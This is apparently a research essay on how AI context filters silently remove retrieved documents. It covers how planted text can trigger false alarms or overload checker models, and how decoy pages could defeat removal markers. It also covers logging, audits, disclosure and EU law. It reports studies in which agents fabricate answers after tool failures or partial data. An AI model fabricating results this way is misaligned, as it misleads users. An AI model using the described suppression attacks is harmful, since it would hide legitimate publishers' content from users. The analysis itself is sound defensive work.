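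In both studies, the answering model refused after reading the planted text. A context filter can have the same effect if the operator sets it to block the answer whenever it detects an attack, because a single planted page could then keep users from seeing what the legitimate pages say. *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (2026) warns that detectors that block the whole input can cause a denial of service.

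Very little text may be enough to make a safety classifier raise a false alarm. In *LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024), Zhang, Xiong and Mao found that about 30 characters of seemingly harmless text could make Llama Guard 3 block more than 97% of users' requests. However, this attack is much harder than leaving a comment on a web page, because the attacker has to insert the text into the template that the user's software adds to every request, for example by breaking into the user's computer.

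An attacker can also overload the checker. Some filters are language models that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. Zhou and colleagues planted text that caused such checkers to reason 13 to 63 times longer than usual. In one multi-agent system, a single check took more than 12 minutes, 148 times the normal delay. Agents that shared the checker but had not read the planted text also waited about two minutes.

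The operator must then decide what happens when a check runs out of time. Zhou and colleagues tested this with a web agent on ten shopping tasks, with a limit of 30 seconds per check. When a timeout counted as approval, the agent submitted a payment without a safety review. When it counted as rejection, the system blocked 34 of the agent's 55 actions. The agent then completed three tasks, compared with five without an attack.

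These checkers judged an agent's actions, but anyone using a reasoning model to screen documents would also have to decide what happens when a check times out. If the filter removes the document, an attacker could suppress a page by making it slow to check. Classifiers that output only a score are probably much less vulnerable, since they produce no reasoning to prolong.

### Real incidents

In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT broke off with an error message whenever it was about to write the name "David Mayer". A few other names had the same effect, and some belonged to people who had publicly complained that ChatGPT made false statements about them. OpenAI confirmed that one of its tools had wrongly flagged the name David Mayer, and ChatGPT could soon write it again. There was no evidence that an outsider had caused the error.

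ChatGPT's name filter acted on its answers, not on retrieved documents, and users could see that something had gone wrong. But Ars Technica pointed out at the time that anyone who put a blocked name on a web page might be able to stop ChatGPT from discussing that page. There seems to be no confirmed case of an outsider making a deployed filter drop somebody else's page. Such an attack would be hard to notice, though, so the lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened.

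### When one source disappears and an answer still comes

*Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026), by Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, is the attack study closest to this case. The researchers planted one document per question to make the model reply fluently without committing to an answer. Across three small models and three question sets, at least 79% of the replies were noncommittal in this way, and fewer than 15% were refusals. The researchers expect users to blame gaps in the documents rather than an attacker. However, the legitimate documents could still be in the model's input, so the experiment measured hedging rather than the removal of a source.

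Other experiments did remove sources, but no outsider was involved. In the stress test by Jiao and colleagues, the filter dropped more than a third of the documents, but the system still answered 72% of the questions correctly. The paper doesn't report how many of the rest were abstentions and how many were wrong answers. In the deletion experiment by Chandradevan and colleagues, the larger Claude models almost never abstained.

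There is separate evidence that planted text can cause false alarms, that filters can remove true documents, and that models often answer anyway. No published study combines these by having an outsider target a particular page, confirming that the filter removed it, and measuring how the answer changed. The attack is plausible, but its success rate is unknown. Researchers could measure it fairly easily by running their own filter, logging what it removes, and comparing the answers with and without the targeted page.

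Silent filtering would help an attacker who gets a page removed by posting a comment on it. The attacker knows which page to watch and can repeat the question to see whether the answer still cites it. The publisher doesn't know anything has changed, so has no reason to look for the comment and delete it. The operator may have a record of the removal, but it will look like a successful defence. Notices of removal would reduce the attacker's advantage, though they might also give attackers some feedback.

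### Defences

One defence is to remove individual passages and keep the rest of the page. Only 6 of the 41 defences in the *Landscape* review work on passages, and the review calls for more that do. Removing passages should work well against a planted comment, especially if the system separates comments from the article before checking either. But it can't help when a filter compares whole documents, and careless removal can leave incomplete text that makes the model more likely to guess.

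Operators can also make a filter's decision less final. *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (2026) proposes an AI search defence that ranks suspected attack documents lower and limits how the model uses any that remain. Unusually, one of its stated goals is to keep legitimate evidence. *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* adds a check on the model's response, which can let through legitimate text that looked suspicious but did not affect the model's behaviour.

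Switching filters off would not prevent suppression, because planted documents can make the model itself refuse to answer. Filters can also catch some of these documents. Those in the jamming study had an average perplexity of 291, compared with 16 for ordinary documents, and perplexity also detected the texts planted by Suo and colleagues. It did not reliably detect the planted documents in *Beyond Explicit Refusals*, which on financial questions looked more natural by this measure than the honest documents. Retrieving more documents weakened the jamming attack but slightly strengthened the one by Suo and colleagues. Limits on repeated queries might be more useful against jamming, since thousands of near-identical questions are easy to notice.

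Operators who retrain a classifier on collected attacks should test each new version on harmless text and measure the results separately for each subject and for well-known names. An overall average could easily miss an attack like the one by Huang and colleagues.

Human reviewers can usually tell an article from the comment underneath it, but not in the few seconds before an answer is due, so they can only restore the page for later questions. Since they can't read every removed page, they should start with the ones whose removal changes the answer most. An attacker could still overwhelm them by triggering many removals.

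An appeals process would involve publishers, who know their own pages best and have a reason to act. A publisher can appeal only if it learns of the removal, which silent filtering prevents. The operator would also have to check who is appealing, or attackers could use the process to restore malicious pages.

An alert for the sudden blocking of a trusted source can work without the publisher's help. Suppose a search returns 1,000 pages a day from a large news site, and the filter normally removes ten. A jump to 60 is very unlikely to be chance. Small sites are harder to protect. If a search returns ten pages a week from the researcher's blog and the filter's false-positive rate is 5%, the filter will wrongly remove at least one page in about 40% of weeks, so a single removal is weak evidence of an attack. An attack on one page of a large site would barely change the site's total, so the operator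 also has to count removals for individual pages. An alert should lead to a review, not automatic reinstatement, because a trusted site that suddenly triggers the filter may have been hacked.

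## Who is told today, and who is responsible

Some AI products now notify users or developers that a filter has removed something. The table compares what Google, Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI say about this in their documentation. "Depends on the app" means the developer building on the service decides what users see.

| Product | What the model doesn't receive | User | Developer or administrator |
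|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini in Google Workspace | Suspicious emails and files | Sees a general notice | No notice described |
| Google Cloud's tool for reading web addresses | Pages that are unsafe, behind a paywall or unreachable | Depends on the app | Gets a status for each address |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot, sensitivity labels | The content of labelled files and emails | Sees the item among the citations | Sets the rule |
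| Microsoft 365 Copilot, external email | All email from outside the organisation | In a test, Copilot said it found no such email | Sets the rule |
| Microsoft's Prompt Shields on Azure | Documents that resemble injections | Depends on the app | Can record each detection |
| Amazon Bedrock, retrieval requests | Whatever the developer's filter blocks | Depends on the app | Learns whether the filter intervened |
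| OpenAI's search tool for developers | Pages on domains the developer has blocked | Depends on the app | Sets the rule and can list the addresses consulted |

None of this documentation describes a message to the person who wrote the removed text.

### What the notices tell people

Gemini has a graded response to suspicious emails and files, and Google's advice for Workspace administrators quotes the messages users see. If Gemini refuses to answer, or the conversation itself contains an injection attempt, the user sees "A security risk was identified and blocked". If Gemini leaves out only some items, the user sees "Some content was excluded for security reasons".

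The second message doesn't identify the excluded item or the problem with it. A user can work out which email is missing from a summary of five, but not which file is missing from an answer that drew on hundreds. Google advises anyone who suspects a mistake to send feedback, which may improve the filter later but doesn't restore the excluded item to the answer.

Google is also inconsistent about what happens when a user asks for a summary of several emails and one is malicious. In its advice for administrators, Google says Gemini leaves that message out, but on its help page for Workspace users, it warns that Gemini may not respond to the prompt at all. Google's *How Gemini Apps help protect users from malicious content & prompt injection* gives the same example and warning for the Gemini app.

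Developers get more detail about web pages. Google Cloud's *UrlContextResult* lists the statuses that can accompany each address a model tried to read: SUCCESS, ERROR, PAYWALL and UNSAFE. A developer can therefore distinguish a page that the service rejected from one that failed to load, which is impossible with a list of citations. But the developer can't tell from UNSAFE whether the service found an injection, malware or offensive text. If the developer's app ignores the status, the user still isn't told that the page was removed.

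Amazon Bedrock, a service for building AI applications, calls its filters guardrails. According to AWS's *Query a knowledge base and generate responses based off the retrieved data*, the guardrails on its combined search-and-answer request check the user's input and the finished answer but not the retrieved references. So a guardrail there can block an answer, but it can't silently drop a document or stop an injection in one from reaching the model. Bedrock's separate retrieval request returns a single field for the whole response, *guardrailAction*, which shows developers whether a guardrail intervened but not which passage it affected. Developers can also apply a guardrail while an agent searches, using the settings in *AgenticRetrieveBedrockGuardrailConfiguration*.

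Copilot's new rule excluding external email can mislead users. Office 365 for IT Pros turned on a preview version and asked Copilot about a message from Google Payments. Copilot replied that it could not find any external email about it, although the message was still in the inbox. A user could reasonably conclude that the email didn't exist. The rule also applies to old email, so the same prompt can produce a different answer after the rule is turned on. It also treats colleagues in a sister company as outsiders if that company runs its own Microsoft 365 system.

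Microsoft's *DLP to restrict processing external emails in M365 Copilot and Copilot Chat* (2026), a notice to administrators about data loss prevention (DLP), doesn't cover what users will see. Microsoft advises administrators to inform their IT, security and helpdesk teams, but its list leaves out the employees who ask Copilot questions. The rule is off unless an administrator enables it. Microsoft plans to start the general release in late January 2027, so it could still improve the wording.

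Copilot is more open about files with sensitivity labels, which Microsoft keeps visible in the citations. But when Office 365 for IT Pros' *Use Data Loss Prevention to Stop Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat from Processing* (2025) tested an early preview, blocked documents left no trace for users and the software produced no audit records, so the removals were silent to the operator too. The reviewer thought it was "nice" that users saw no trace, and a file's title alone can indeed give away a secret. The lack of audit records is harder to defend, since an administrator who sets a rule needs to know what it blocks.

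Publishers can now get some figures from OpenAI, but none about filtering. On November 10, 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing Businesses in ChatGPT* announced a portal where businesses can see how people engage with them in ChatGPT. *Businesses gain ChatGPT click and mention counts in OpenAI's Business Hub* (Rijo, 2026) gives an example of 690 mentions and 24 clicks in 28 days. OpenAI doesn't reveal the prompts behind the mentions. If the security researcher qualified for an account and saw mentions fall from 690 to 100, the researcher couldn't tell from the figures whether people had stopped asking, the search had changed, or a filter had started dropping the researcher's articles.

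### Where responsibility falls between the parties

A notice is only a small part of accountability. Somebody also has to keep a record of the removal, explain the decision, let the affected party contest it, and correct any errors. The table shows what each party can do.

| Party | Record | Explanation | Contesting | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter's vendor | Has the score and filter version, but perhaps not the question or answer | Can explain what the filter reacts to | Hears from customers, seldom from publishers | Can retrain the filter |
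| Operator | Can log everything, unless the vendor returns only the pages that pass | Can explain the threshold and the action taken | Can run an appeals process | Can restore the page or change the threshold |
| Model's developer | Has at most the input the model received | Can explain why the model guessed instead of abstaining | Has no removal decision to reverse | Can train the model to abstain more reliably |
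| User | Has the answer and any notice | Needs to know that evidence is missing | Can complain, given a reason to suspect a problem | Can look elsewhere |
| Publisher | Has the page and the web server's log of visits | Needs to know which text set off the filter | Can make the best case for the page, but rarely knows of the removal | Can delete a planted comment or reword a passage |

Suppose the filter drops the researcher's article because it scored 0.62 and the threshold was 0.5. The vendor can argue that it supplied only a score and the operator chose the threshold. The operator can reply that it followed the vendor's recommendation and could not test it. Unless their contract settles who is responsible, the researcher could go back and forth between them.

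A similar gap exists between the filter and the model. The user has been told that a vulnerable router is safe, but the filter worked within its published error rate and the model accurately summarised the documents it received. Each company can show that its component met its specification. Only someone responsible for the finished answer has a reason to fix how the two work together.

The user sees the wrong answer but doesn't know about the article, while the researcher who published the article knows it is correct but never sees the answer. Together they could establish the error, but only the operator can connect them.

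Some companies fill several roles, which should make responsibility clearer. Google, for example, builds the Gemini model, runs the assistant and supplies its filter. But with Copilot's email rule, the customer's administrator decides to block the email, and Microsoft's software produces the reply that no email was found. An employee who complains to the helpdesk may reach somebody who knows about the rule but can't change the reply.

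Correcting the filter also doesn't help people who have already received a wrong answer. If the operator restores the article on Friday, a user who asked on Monday may still have an unsafe router. Only the operator could find that user, and only if its records show which documents the filter removed for each answer.

The operator is the sensible first point of contact for complaints because it chooses the filter, sets the threshold and has the question that was asked. To handle complaints, it needs a contract with the filter's vendor that entitles it to the removed text and the reason for each removal. Otherwise it can only pass complaints to the vendor, which has no relationship with the people making them.

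### What a useful log entry holds

A log needs enough detail for somebody to reconstruct the decision. For each removal, a useful entry would hold:

- the time, the user's question, the search query that found the document, and its rank in the results
- the document's address and a copy of the text as the system retrieved it
- the exact passages removed, including any hidden text or comments that an earlier cleaning step discarded
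- the filter's name and version, the score, the threshold, and the rule or category that applied
- the rest of the model's input, including any document that took the removed one's place
- the model's version and settings, and its answer
- who received a marker or notice, and its wording
- the outcome of any later review or appeal.

The copy of the text is essential. If the log holds only an address, a reviewer may open the page a week later, after its owner has deleted the comment that set off the filter, and conclude that the filter malfunctioned. With the copy and the rest of the input, the operator can rerun the question with the document restored. The log should also include a sample of the documents that passed, because the operator needs them to estimate the false-positive rate.

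Storage is unlikely to be the obstacle. A service that handles a million questions a day and retrieves ten documents for each, at about 5 kilobytes of text per document, retrieves about 50 gigabytes of text a day. If 40% of questions lose at least one document, as in the earlier example with a 5% false-positive rate, keeping the full input for those questions takes about 20 gigabytes a day.

Privacy is a more serious problem, because the log would contain people's questions and, in a company, the text of confidential files. The operator therefore has to limit who can read the log and how long entries are kept. The log also collects attacks in one place, so a reviewer who asked an ordinary AI assistant to summarise the day's removals would expose it to every injection the filter had caught that day.

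### What outsiders could learn about Reddit's fall

Outsiders can learn little without access to such records. For example, in August 2026, ChatGPT appeared to stop citing Reddit for most questions within about a week. The cause is unknown, and there is no evidence that a safety filter was involved.

The figures come from Promptwatch, a company that automatically puts questions to chatbots and counts their citations. Reddit's share of ChatGPT Search citations averaged 3.83% from July 18 to August 7 and 0.52% from August 14 to 17, a fall of 86.4%. Promptwatch also found that citations of Reddit had fallen by 31% in Google's AI Mode and 11% in AI Overviews. According to Axios' *Reddit fades from ChatGPT citations* (2026), Promptwatch could not rule out a fault in its own data collection. Such a fault might explain part of all three falls, but OpenAI and Google could also have made unrelated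 changes.

The first suspected cause of the drop in Reddit citations was a change in how ChatGPT searches. On August 8, the share of its background queries limited to a single website jumped from 0.37% to 16.8%, and the average number of queries per answer rose from about 1.08 to 1.83. Search Engine Journal's *Why Reddit’s ChatGPT Citation Drop Isn’t Fully Explained* points out that the timing only partly fits. Reddit's share fell from the high 3s to the mid 2s, in percent, that day, but it didn't collapse until August 14, when the new query pattern had been stable for almost a week.

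A site's share of citations can also fall without the site being cited less often. Suppose the extra queries increased citations of every other site by the same factor of 1.7, while citations of Reddit stayed level. Reddit's share would then drop from 3.83% to about 2.3%, which is close to what happened on August 8. For Reddit's share to reach 0.52% this way, citations of other sites would have had to grow more than sevenfold, so the second drop probably has a different explanation.

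Willison (2026), in *ChatGPT search now uses the site:operator at scale*, tried to find out whether OpenAI had changed ChatGPT's standing instructions to discourage it from using Reddit. He couldn't, because OpenAI conceals those instructions, and the most thorough leaked collection he knew of showed no relevant change. He also cautioned that Promptwatch's figures cover only the prompts it tracks. OpenAI did not respond when the news site Gizmodo asked for comment.

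*ChatGPT Searches Individual Subreddits By Name* (Mohanadasan, 2026) reports one test in which ChatGPT searched a single Reddit forum by name, going back ten years, and took six of its eight citations from that forum. This example rules out a complete block on Reddit, but it can't show why ChatGPT cites Reddit so much less on other questions.

An earlier fall in Reddit's share, from roughly 10% to 2% in September 2025, is not much better understood. It happened at about the time Google stopped letting automated tools fetch 100 search results at once, which may have cut ChatGPT's data suppliers off from the lower-ranked results where Reddit threads often appear. But Klonick and DiResta report that Semrush, a search analytics company, thought this change alone probably couldn't explain so large a fall. They add that outsiders needed weeks of investigation even to identify this possible cause,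 and that the fall took more than 10% off Reddit's share price.

Other publishers have since had the same experience. *ChatGPT citation drops look like unannounced Google core updates* (Crowe, 2026) reports that ChatGPT's citations of major publishers fell by up to 90% while their Google rankings stayed steady. The steady rankings suggest that the publishers' pages had not become worse or harder to reach, but they don't show whether ChatGPT stopped finding the pages, began filtering them out, or still read them but cited other sources.

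### How an outside audit could work

Auditors can learn more by running an experiment than by counting citations. They could publish pairs of test pages about flaws in invented routers, so that no model could answer from memory. One page in each pair would describe the flaw in plain words, and the other would also quote the commands an intruder might use. The auditors would then ask the AI system about each router and count how often the answer mentioned the flaw.

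The two versions should otherwise be as alike as possible, and the auditors should decide at random which website gets which version. As a control, they also need a third version with a harmless passage of the same length as the quoted commands. If the flaw appears in 80% of answers for the plain pages, 79% for the pages with harmless extra text and 60% for those with commands, the commands very probably caused the drop.

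To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 60% at the usual 5% significance level, the auditors need to test about 80 pages of each kind. For a fall from 80% to 75%, they need about 1,100 of each kind. Asking about the same page repeatedly doesn't help much, because a filter will usually treat that page the same way each time.

Paired questions can help auditors find where information was lost. Suppose a page gives both the router's flaw and its wireless range. If the system can report the range but not the flaw, it has read at least part of the page, so the filter may have cut a passage, or the model may have declined to discuss the flaw. If it can report neither, it may have lost the whole page. The auditors could then give the system the page's address. If it can now read the page, the search probably missed it or ranked it too low. The auditors can also check their server logs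 to see whether the system fetched the page while answering, though a system using a stored copy would leave no record there.

Google Cloud's status codes allow an easier test. An auditor with a developer account could submit the addresses of all the test pages and count how many of each version come back as UNSAFE. This would measure false positives directly, but only for that tool. The filters in Google's consumer products may differ.

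The quoted commands must be harmless, because other people's AI assistants could find the pages too. The auditors should take the pages down afterwards, or the routers they invented could turn up in real answers.

An outside audit can show that a system treats two kinds of page differently, but usually not which component is responsible. A filter that drops a page and a model that reads the page but ignores it can produce the same answer. The audit also can't show how many real pages the filter removes, because its test pages are new websites about fictional routers, which are not typical of the web. An operator might recognise the test pages and treat them specially. Even a clean result holds only for the day of the test, because the operator can change the filter's threshold at any time afterwards.

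### What EU law requires

No rule in the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) or AI Act clearly requires an operator to tell anyone when a filter drops a web page from a single answer. The closest is Article 17 of the DSA, which requires a hosting service to send a person a statement of reasons when it removes, hides or demotes their content for being illegal or breaking the service's terms. The statement must give the facts behind the decision, disclose any use of automation, and explain how to challenge the decision.

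Article 17 probably doesn't help the security researcher. A hosting service stores information at the request of the person who provides it, and the researcher never asked an AI company to store the article. The duty also applies only if the service has the person's contact details. The article is still public on the web, so the operator could argue that it has restricted nothing.

The argument for a statement of reasons is stronger when someone has given the operator material. Businesses can now upload product lists to ChatGPT through OpenAI's portal. If OpenAI disabled a list for breaking its policies, the business could plausibly claim a statement of reasons. Even though Google hosts a user's email, the argument is weaker when Gemini leaves a message out of one summary, because the message stays in the user's inbox.

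The DSA covers AI search. The European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on August 31, 2026 (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). The class covers search services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and ChatGPT's search function has about 159 million. The designation doesn't make ChatGPT a hosting service for the pages it finds. The Commission and OpenAI had treated ChatGPT as subject to the general rules for search engines since 2024 (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*). It is unsettled whether the stricter rules that come with designation also cover ordinary chat, in which the model may answer without searching.

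Those stricter rules will apply to ChatGPT from January 2027 and will require OpenAI to assess and reduce systemic risks, undergo independent audits and give researchers access to data. The law names harm to media pluralism as one of those risks, so Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that the assessment should cover how ChatGPT's choice of sources affects publishers' visibility. On that reading, OpenAI would have to examine a filter that persistently dropped security blogs or small news sites, but it wouldn't have to notify the owner of any particular page.

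Researchers vetted by the authorities may request internal data to study systemic risks, which could give them some of the evidence that an outside audit can't. AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit organisation, is already using this right to investigate whether Google's AI Overviews harm media pluralism by taking clicks from news sites. A request for ChatGPT's removal logs seems possible under the same rule, if OpenAI keeps them. Unvetted researchers have a right only to data that is publicly accessible on the service's interface, where a silently filtered page never appears.

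The AI Act requires only high-risk systems to log events automatically. The companies that provide these systems and the organisations that use them must keep the logs for at least six months. Software that screens job applications is generally high-risk, but an assistant that answers questions about routers is not. The law firm Cooley reports that an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, took effect on July 27, 2026 and postponed these duties. According to VdA, another law firm, the high-risk rules now apply from December 2, 2027 to stand-alone systems and from August 2, 2028 to systems built into products.

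Even for high-risk systems, the Act doesn't list retrieved documents among the things to log. It requires records of events that help identify risks and monitor how the system works. A filter deleting part of an applicant's CV seems to be such an event, but a provider could read the rule more narrowly and log only that the filter ran.

The Act's general transparency duties don't cover removed documents. Providers must make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, and must mark AI-generated content so that software can detect it. According to VdA, the marking duty has been postponed to December 2, 2026. A correctly marked answer about the router could still omit the flaw without any sign that a page had been removed.

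A rejected job applicant may have a stronger claim. The Act gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation relies on certain high-risk systems for a decision that significantly affects them. The employer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. If a filter removed the paragraph about the applicant's most relevant job, a meaningful explanation should probably mention the removal, but the employer can include it only if the software recorded it.

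## Whether the model should be told

Logs and audits can help people correct a filter after it has made a mistake. A removal marker works earlier, because the model receives it while writing the answer. Its value depends on how much a reader can infer from a removal and on what models do with the information.

### What a removal reveals

Suppose that half of all routers of a certain kind have a security flaw. If a router has a flaw, the search finds a report of it 90% of the time. If it has none, the search still finds a mistaken report 10% of the time. The filter removes 30% of these reports, right or wrong, and nothing else. In 1,000 such questions, the average outcome would be:

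| | Report reaches the reader | Filter removes the report | Search finds no report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Router has a flaw | 315 | 135 | 50 |
| Router has no flaw | 35 | 15 | 450 |

Now suppose that a reader, who could be a model or a person, sees no report. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives

P(flaw | evidence) = P(evidence | flaw) × P(flaw) ÷ P(evidence)

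Both starting probabilities are 50%, so they cancel out. The result depends on what the reader knows about the filter:

- A reader who is unaware of the filter assumes that the search found nothing. That happens with probability 0.1 if there is a flaw and 0.9 if there is none, so the reader puts the flaw at 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9) = 10%.
- A reader who knows that the filter exists, and how often it acts, allows for both explanations. The probability of seeing no report is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.37 with a flaw and 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.93 without one. The flaw's probability is 0.37 ÷ (0.37 + 0.93), or about 28%.
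- A reader who learns that the filter removed a document knows that it was a report. The probability of a removal is 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 with a flaw and 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03 without one, which gives 0.27 ÷ (0.27 + 0.03) = 90%.

The reader would also have reached 90% by seeing a report, since the filter removes right and wrong reports equally often. The report would still be more useful, because it could include the affected models and a fix.

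The reader receives no report in 650 of the 1,000 cases. A reader unaware of the filtering expects 10% of these routers, or 65, to be flawed, but 185 are. If filtering were marked, 150 of these cases would have a marker, and 135 of those routers would be flawed. The other 500 cases would have no marker, and 50 of those routers would be flawed. A reader who can rely on markers can therefore trust the 10% estimate when no marker appears.

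A suppression attack would make these inferences wrong. If an attacker gets the filter to remove every report, a reader who still assumes a removal rate of 30% will estimate a 28% chance that the router is flawed. The correct estimate is the original 50%, because when no report can get through, the absence of one is not evidence either way. A marker would still work, because the filter would remove nine times as many reports about flawed routers as about sound ones.

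An attacker could defeat the marker by planting a decoy page that the search always finds and the filter always removes. The marker would then appear on every question and carry no information, so the reader should go back to 28%. A reader who doesn't know about the decoy will say 90%, so a competitor could use one to make a sound router look unsafe.

Ordinary attacks have the same effect. In the router example, a good filter removes the forum thread whether or not the flaw is real. The 90% figure assumes that the filter removes only flaw reports, which no real filter would do.

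### Whether models notice gaps by themselves

Markers would matter less if models could tell unaided that something was missing. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested a simple version of this skill. The researchers gave 14 models a poem, a sequence of numbers or a set of code changes, and a copy with about a tenth of the lines deleted, then asked which lines were missing. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning on, scored 71.2% on a measure that penalises both missed lines and wrongly listed ones. When the researchers added lines to poems instead, the three models they tested found almost all of them.

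The researchers then put a placeholder at each gap, which raised the scores of three models by an average of about 16 percentage points, a relative gain of 35.7%. The words "missing line" helped more than a row of underscores. Fu and colleagues suspect that the difficulty arises because a model can attend to a placeholder but not to a deleted line.

These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the result is now mainly of historical interest. The test also differs from silent filtering, which leaves the model with only the remaining text. The test gave its models the original text as well, so a short program could have found the missing lines by comparing the two versions.

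Newer work suggests that finding omissions is hard without the original for comparison. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) asked models to review lists of acceptable answers. When two entries were missing, models with 7 to 14 billion parameters recovered them 10% to 15% of the time, and they suggested about one addition per list even when nothing was missing. A frontier model suggested additions more readily, but the study couldn't distinguish its success rate on omissions from its false-alarm rate. A general warning that documents may be missing could therefore lead a model to guess at their contents.

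*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) found a similar weakness in models that check AI-written clinical notes. It notes that such a checker can't use placeholders, because anyone who knew where to put them would already have found the omission. Operators of context filters can use them, because the software can record exactly what it removes.

### How models respond when they are told

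A marker in the wrong place can make dishonest answers more common. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for facts that it could get only from a tool, such as the balance of an invented bank account. The tool never returned a usable value. When it reported an error, the model gave no dishonest answers in 172 cases. When it reported success but returned the word "REDACTED" in place of the value, 45.3% of the answers were dishonest, the highest rate for any type of failure.

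The researchers counted an answer as dishonest if it presented an unusable value as real or gave a false reason for withholding one. Some of the 45.3% may only have repeated "REDACTED" as the balance, which would fool few users. But the results were so different when the tool reported an error that its status message must matter a great deal. A marker in the data is easy to mishandle when the status message reports success.

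Sethi and colleagues instructed the model to write "OK" or "FAILED" as the retrieval status before answering, and explained when to use each. Across all types of failure, dishonest answers fell from 14.1% to 0.87%. None of the nine agent frameworks they examined included instructions for what the model should do when a tool fails, so an operator who adds markers will probably have to add instructions as well.

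Filtering usually removes only part of the evidence, and partial results seem especially risky. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, caused tools to fail in 2,100 runs by four AI agents. When a tool returned partial data with no error message, the agents presented a wrong answer as fact in 38.3% of runs and admitted failure in 22.2%. In one example, an agent added up half the rows of a table and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750.

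When the computer denied permission to read a file, the agents gave a false answer in 15.3% of runs and admitted failure in 78.1%. These tasks were much harder to complete than those with partial data, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of telling the agents that data is missing. Still, false answers made up 63% of the failures with partial data and 16% of those with denied permission. Silent filtering resembles the partial-data case because the remaining pages look like a normal set of results.

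The deletion experiment by Chandradevan and colleagues is the closest test in a retrieval system. They let the search return irrelevant passages and also tried several messages that reported a problem. The table shows how often each agent abstained, in per cent, when the collection no longer held the answer. Natural Questions comes before the slash and HotpotQA after it.

| What the search tool returned | Qwen3-8B | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Claude Opus 5.5 |
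|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant passages | 15.2 / 12.3 | 15.6 / 40.7 | 0.8 / 2.3 | 0.4 / 2.0 |
| The passages, with a warning of low confidence | 20.6 / 16.0 | 17.5 / 41.3 | 1.6 / 2.3 | 0.8 / 2.3 |
| Only a code for "no result" | 83.3 / 96.0 | 25.3 / 74.0 | 3.1 / 4.7 | 1.6 / 2.0 |
| The code and an explanation | 90.7 / 97.3 | 34.2 / 80.3 | 1.6 / 4.0 | 2.7 / 4.7 |
| The code, an explanation and advice to search again or answer "unknown" | 94.9 / 98.7 | 69.6 / 91.7 | 6.2 / 4.7 | 5.4 / 7.3 |

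Qwen3-8B and Haiku usually abstained more when the message was more explicit. Sonnet and Opus mostly answered from memory whatever the message, which isn't necessarily a fault. On Natural Questions, the message with an explanation raised Opus's correct answers from 41.6% to 46.3% and lowered its wrong ones from 52.9% to 46.3%. The same message raised Sonnet's average number of searches per question from 2.2 to 4.3.

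Search-R1, the small search model, also searched more but still almost never abstained. In 72% of its wrong answers after such messages, its reasoning described a finding that the search had not returned.

The low-confidence warning is the message most like a removal marker, because it came with passages, and it had almost no effect. However, it warned only that the results might be irrelevant. A specific message, such as "the filter removed a security article", might work better. All the other messages replaced the passages, so the experiment doesn't show how a model responds to a marker next to several good pages.

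Filter software can report every removal without guessing, though it may not be able to tell whether the missing page mattered. That certainty about removals is a clear advantage over the search tools in this experiment, which have to guess whether they have failed. When the researchers used a language model to make that guess for Qwen3-8B on Natural Questions, the tool reported a problem on 61% of the questions it couldn't answer and 28% of those it could.

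Even a clear marker can't replace the missing information. *RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026) tested a filter that replaces suspicious tool outputs with a note saying they were omitted because a prompt injection was detected. With Gemma 4 12B as the agent, the filter cut the success rate of attacks from 39.5% to 16.1%, but the share of tasks the agent completed while under attack also fell, from 64.0% to 42.9%. The paper didn't test the filter without the note, so the note's own effect is unknown.

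No published experiment appears to compare the same partial removal with and without a marker. Researchers could easily run one by filtering out one page of five, inserting a marker in half the runs, and counting how often the model hedges, searches again or gives a wrong answer. They would also need runs in which the missing page was irrelevant, to see whether the marker makes the model decline to answer when it doesn't need to.

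### What a marker could contain

Suppose the filter has removed both the security researcher's article and the forum thread. An operator could tell the model about this in at least four ways:

| Design | Example | What the model could do | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare marker | "The filter removed material." | Hedge, search again, or tell the user that its sources are incomplete | It abstains although nothing useful is missing |
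| Count | "The filter removed 2 of 5 pages." | Judge how much of the evidence is missing | Attackers raise the number with planted pages |
| Reason category | "Reason: possible attack commands." | Search for a page without commands, or give the user the reason | It guesses what the page contained, or calls the publisher malicious |
| Neutral summary | "One page reports a flaw in this router." | Mention a possible flaw and look for confirmation | The summary is wrong or passes on hostile text |

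A bare marker is the simplest design and reveals the least to an attacker. But if the search always finds the forum thread, the marker always appears, so seeing it leaves the probability of a flaw at 28%. Frequent markers could also make a cautious model much less useful. In the earlier example with a 5% false-positive rate, a model that abstained whenever it saw a marker would leave about 40% of questions unanswered, even without any attacks.

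A bare marker can be more informative if it stands where the filter cut a passage. For example, if the marker comes directly after the words "The affected models are", the model can infer what kind of fact is missing and search for it. *AbsenceBench* used markers of this kind. A single marker at the end of the input would not help the model in the same way.

A count of removed documents adds information if the number of attacks is predictable. Suppose the forum thread is the only attack, and the search always finds it. If no report has reached the model, the probability of a flaw is 10% after one removal and 90% after two. Attackers can easily destroy this signal by varying the number of pages they plant. If they are equally likely to plant one page or two, two removals could be either one attack and a report or two attacks and no report, and the probability of a flaw returns to 28%.

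A reason category helps only if it separates attacks from articles about attacks. Detectors for prompt injection often confuse the two, and both would then get the same label. The marker's wording also matters, because a model told that a page "contained an attack" may warn the user against a researcher's website that only described one. "The filter flagged this page as a possible attack" is more accurate and less likely to harm an innocent publisher.

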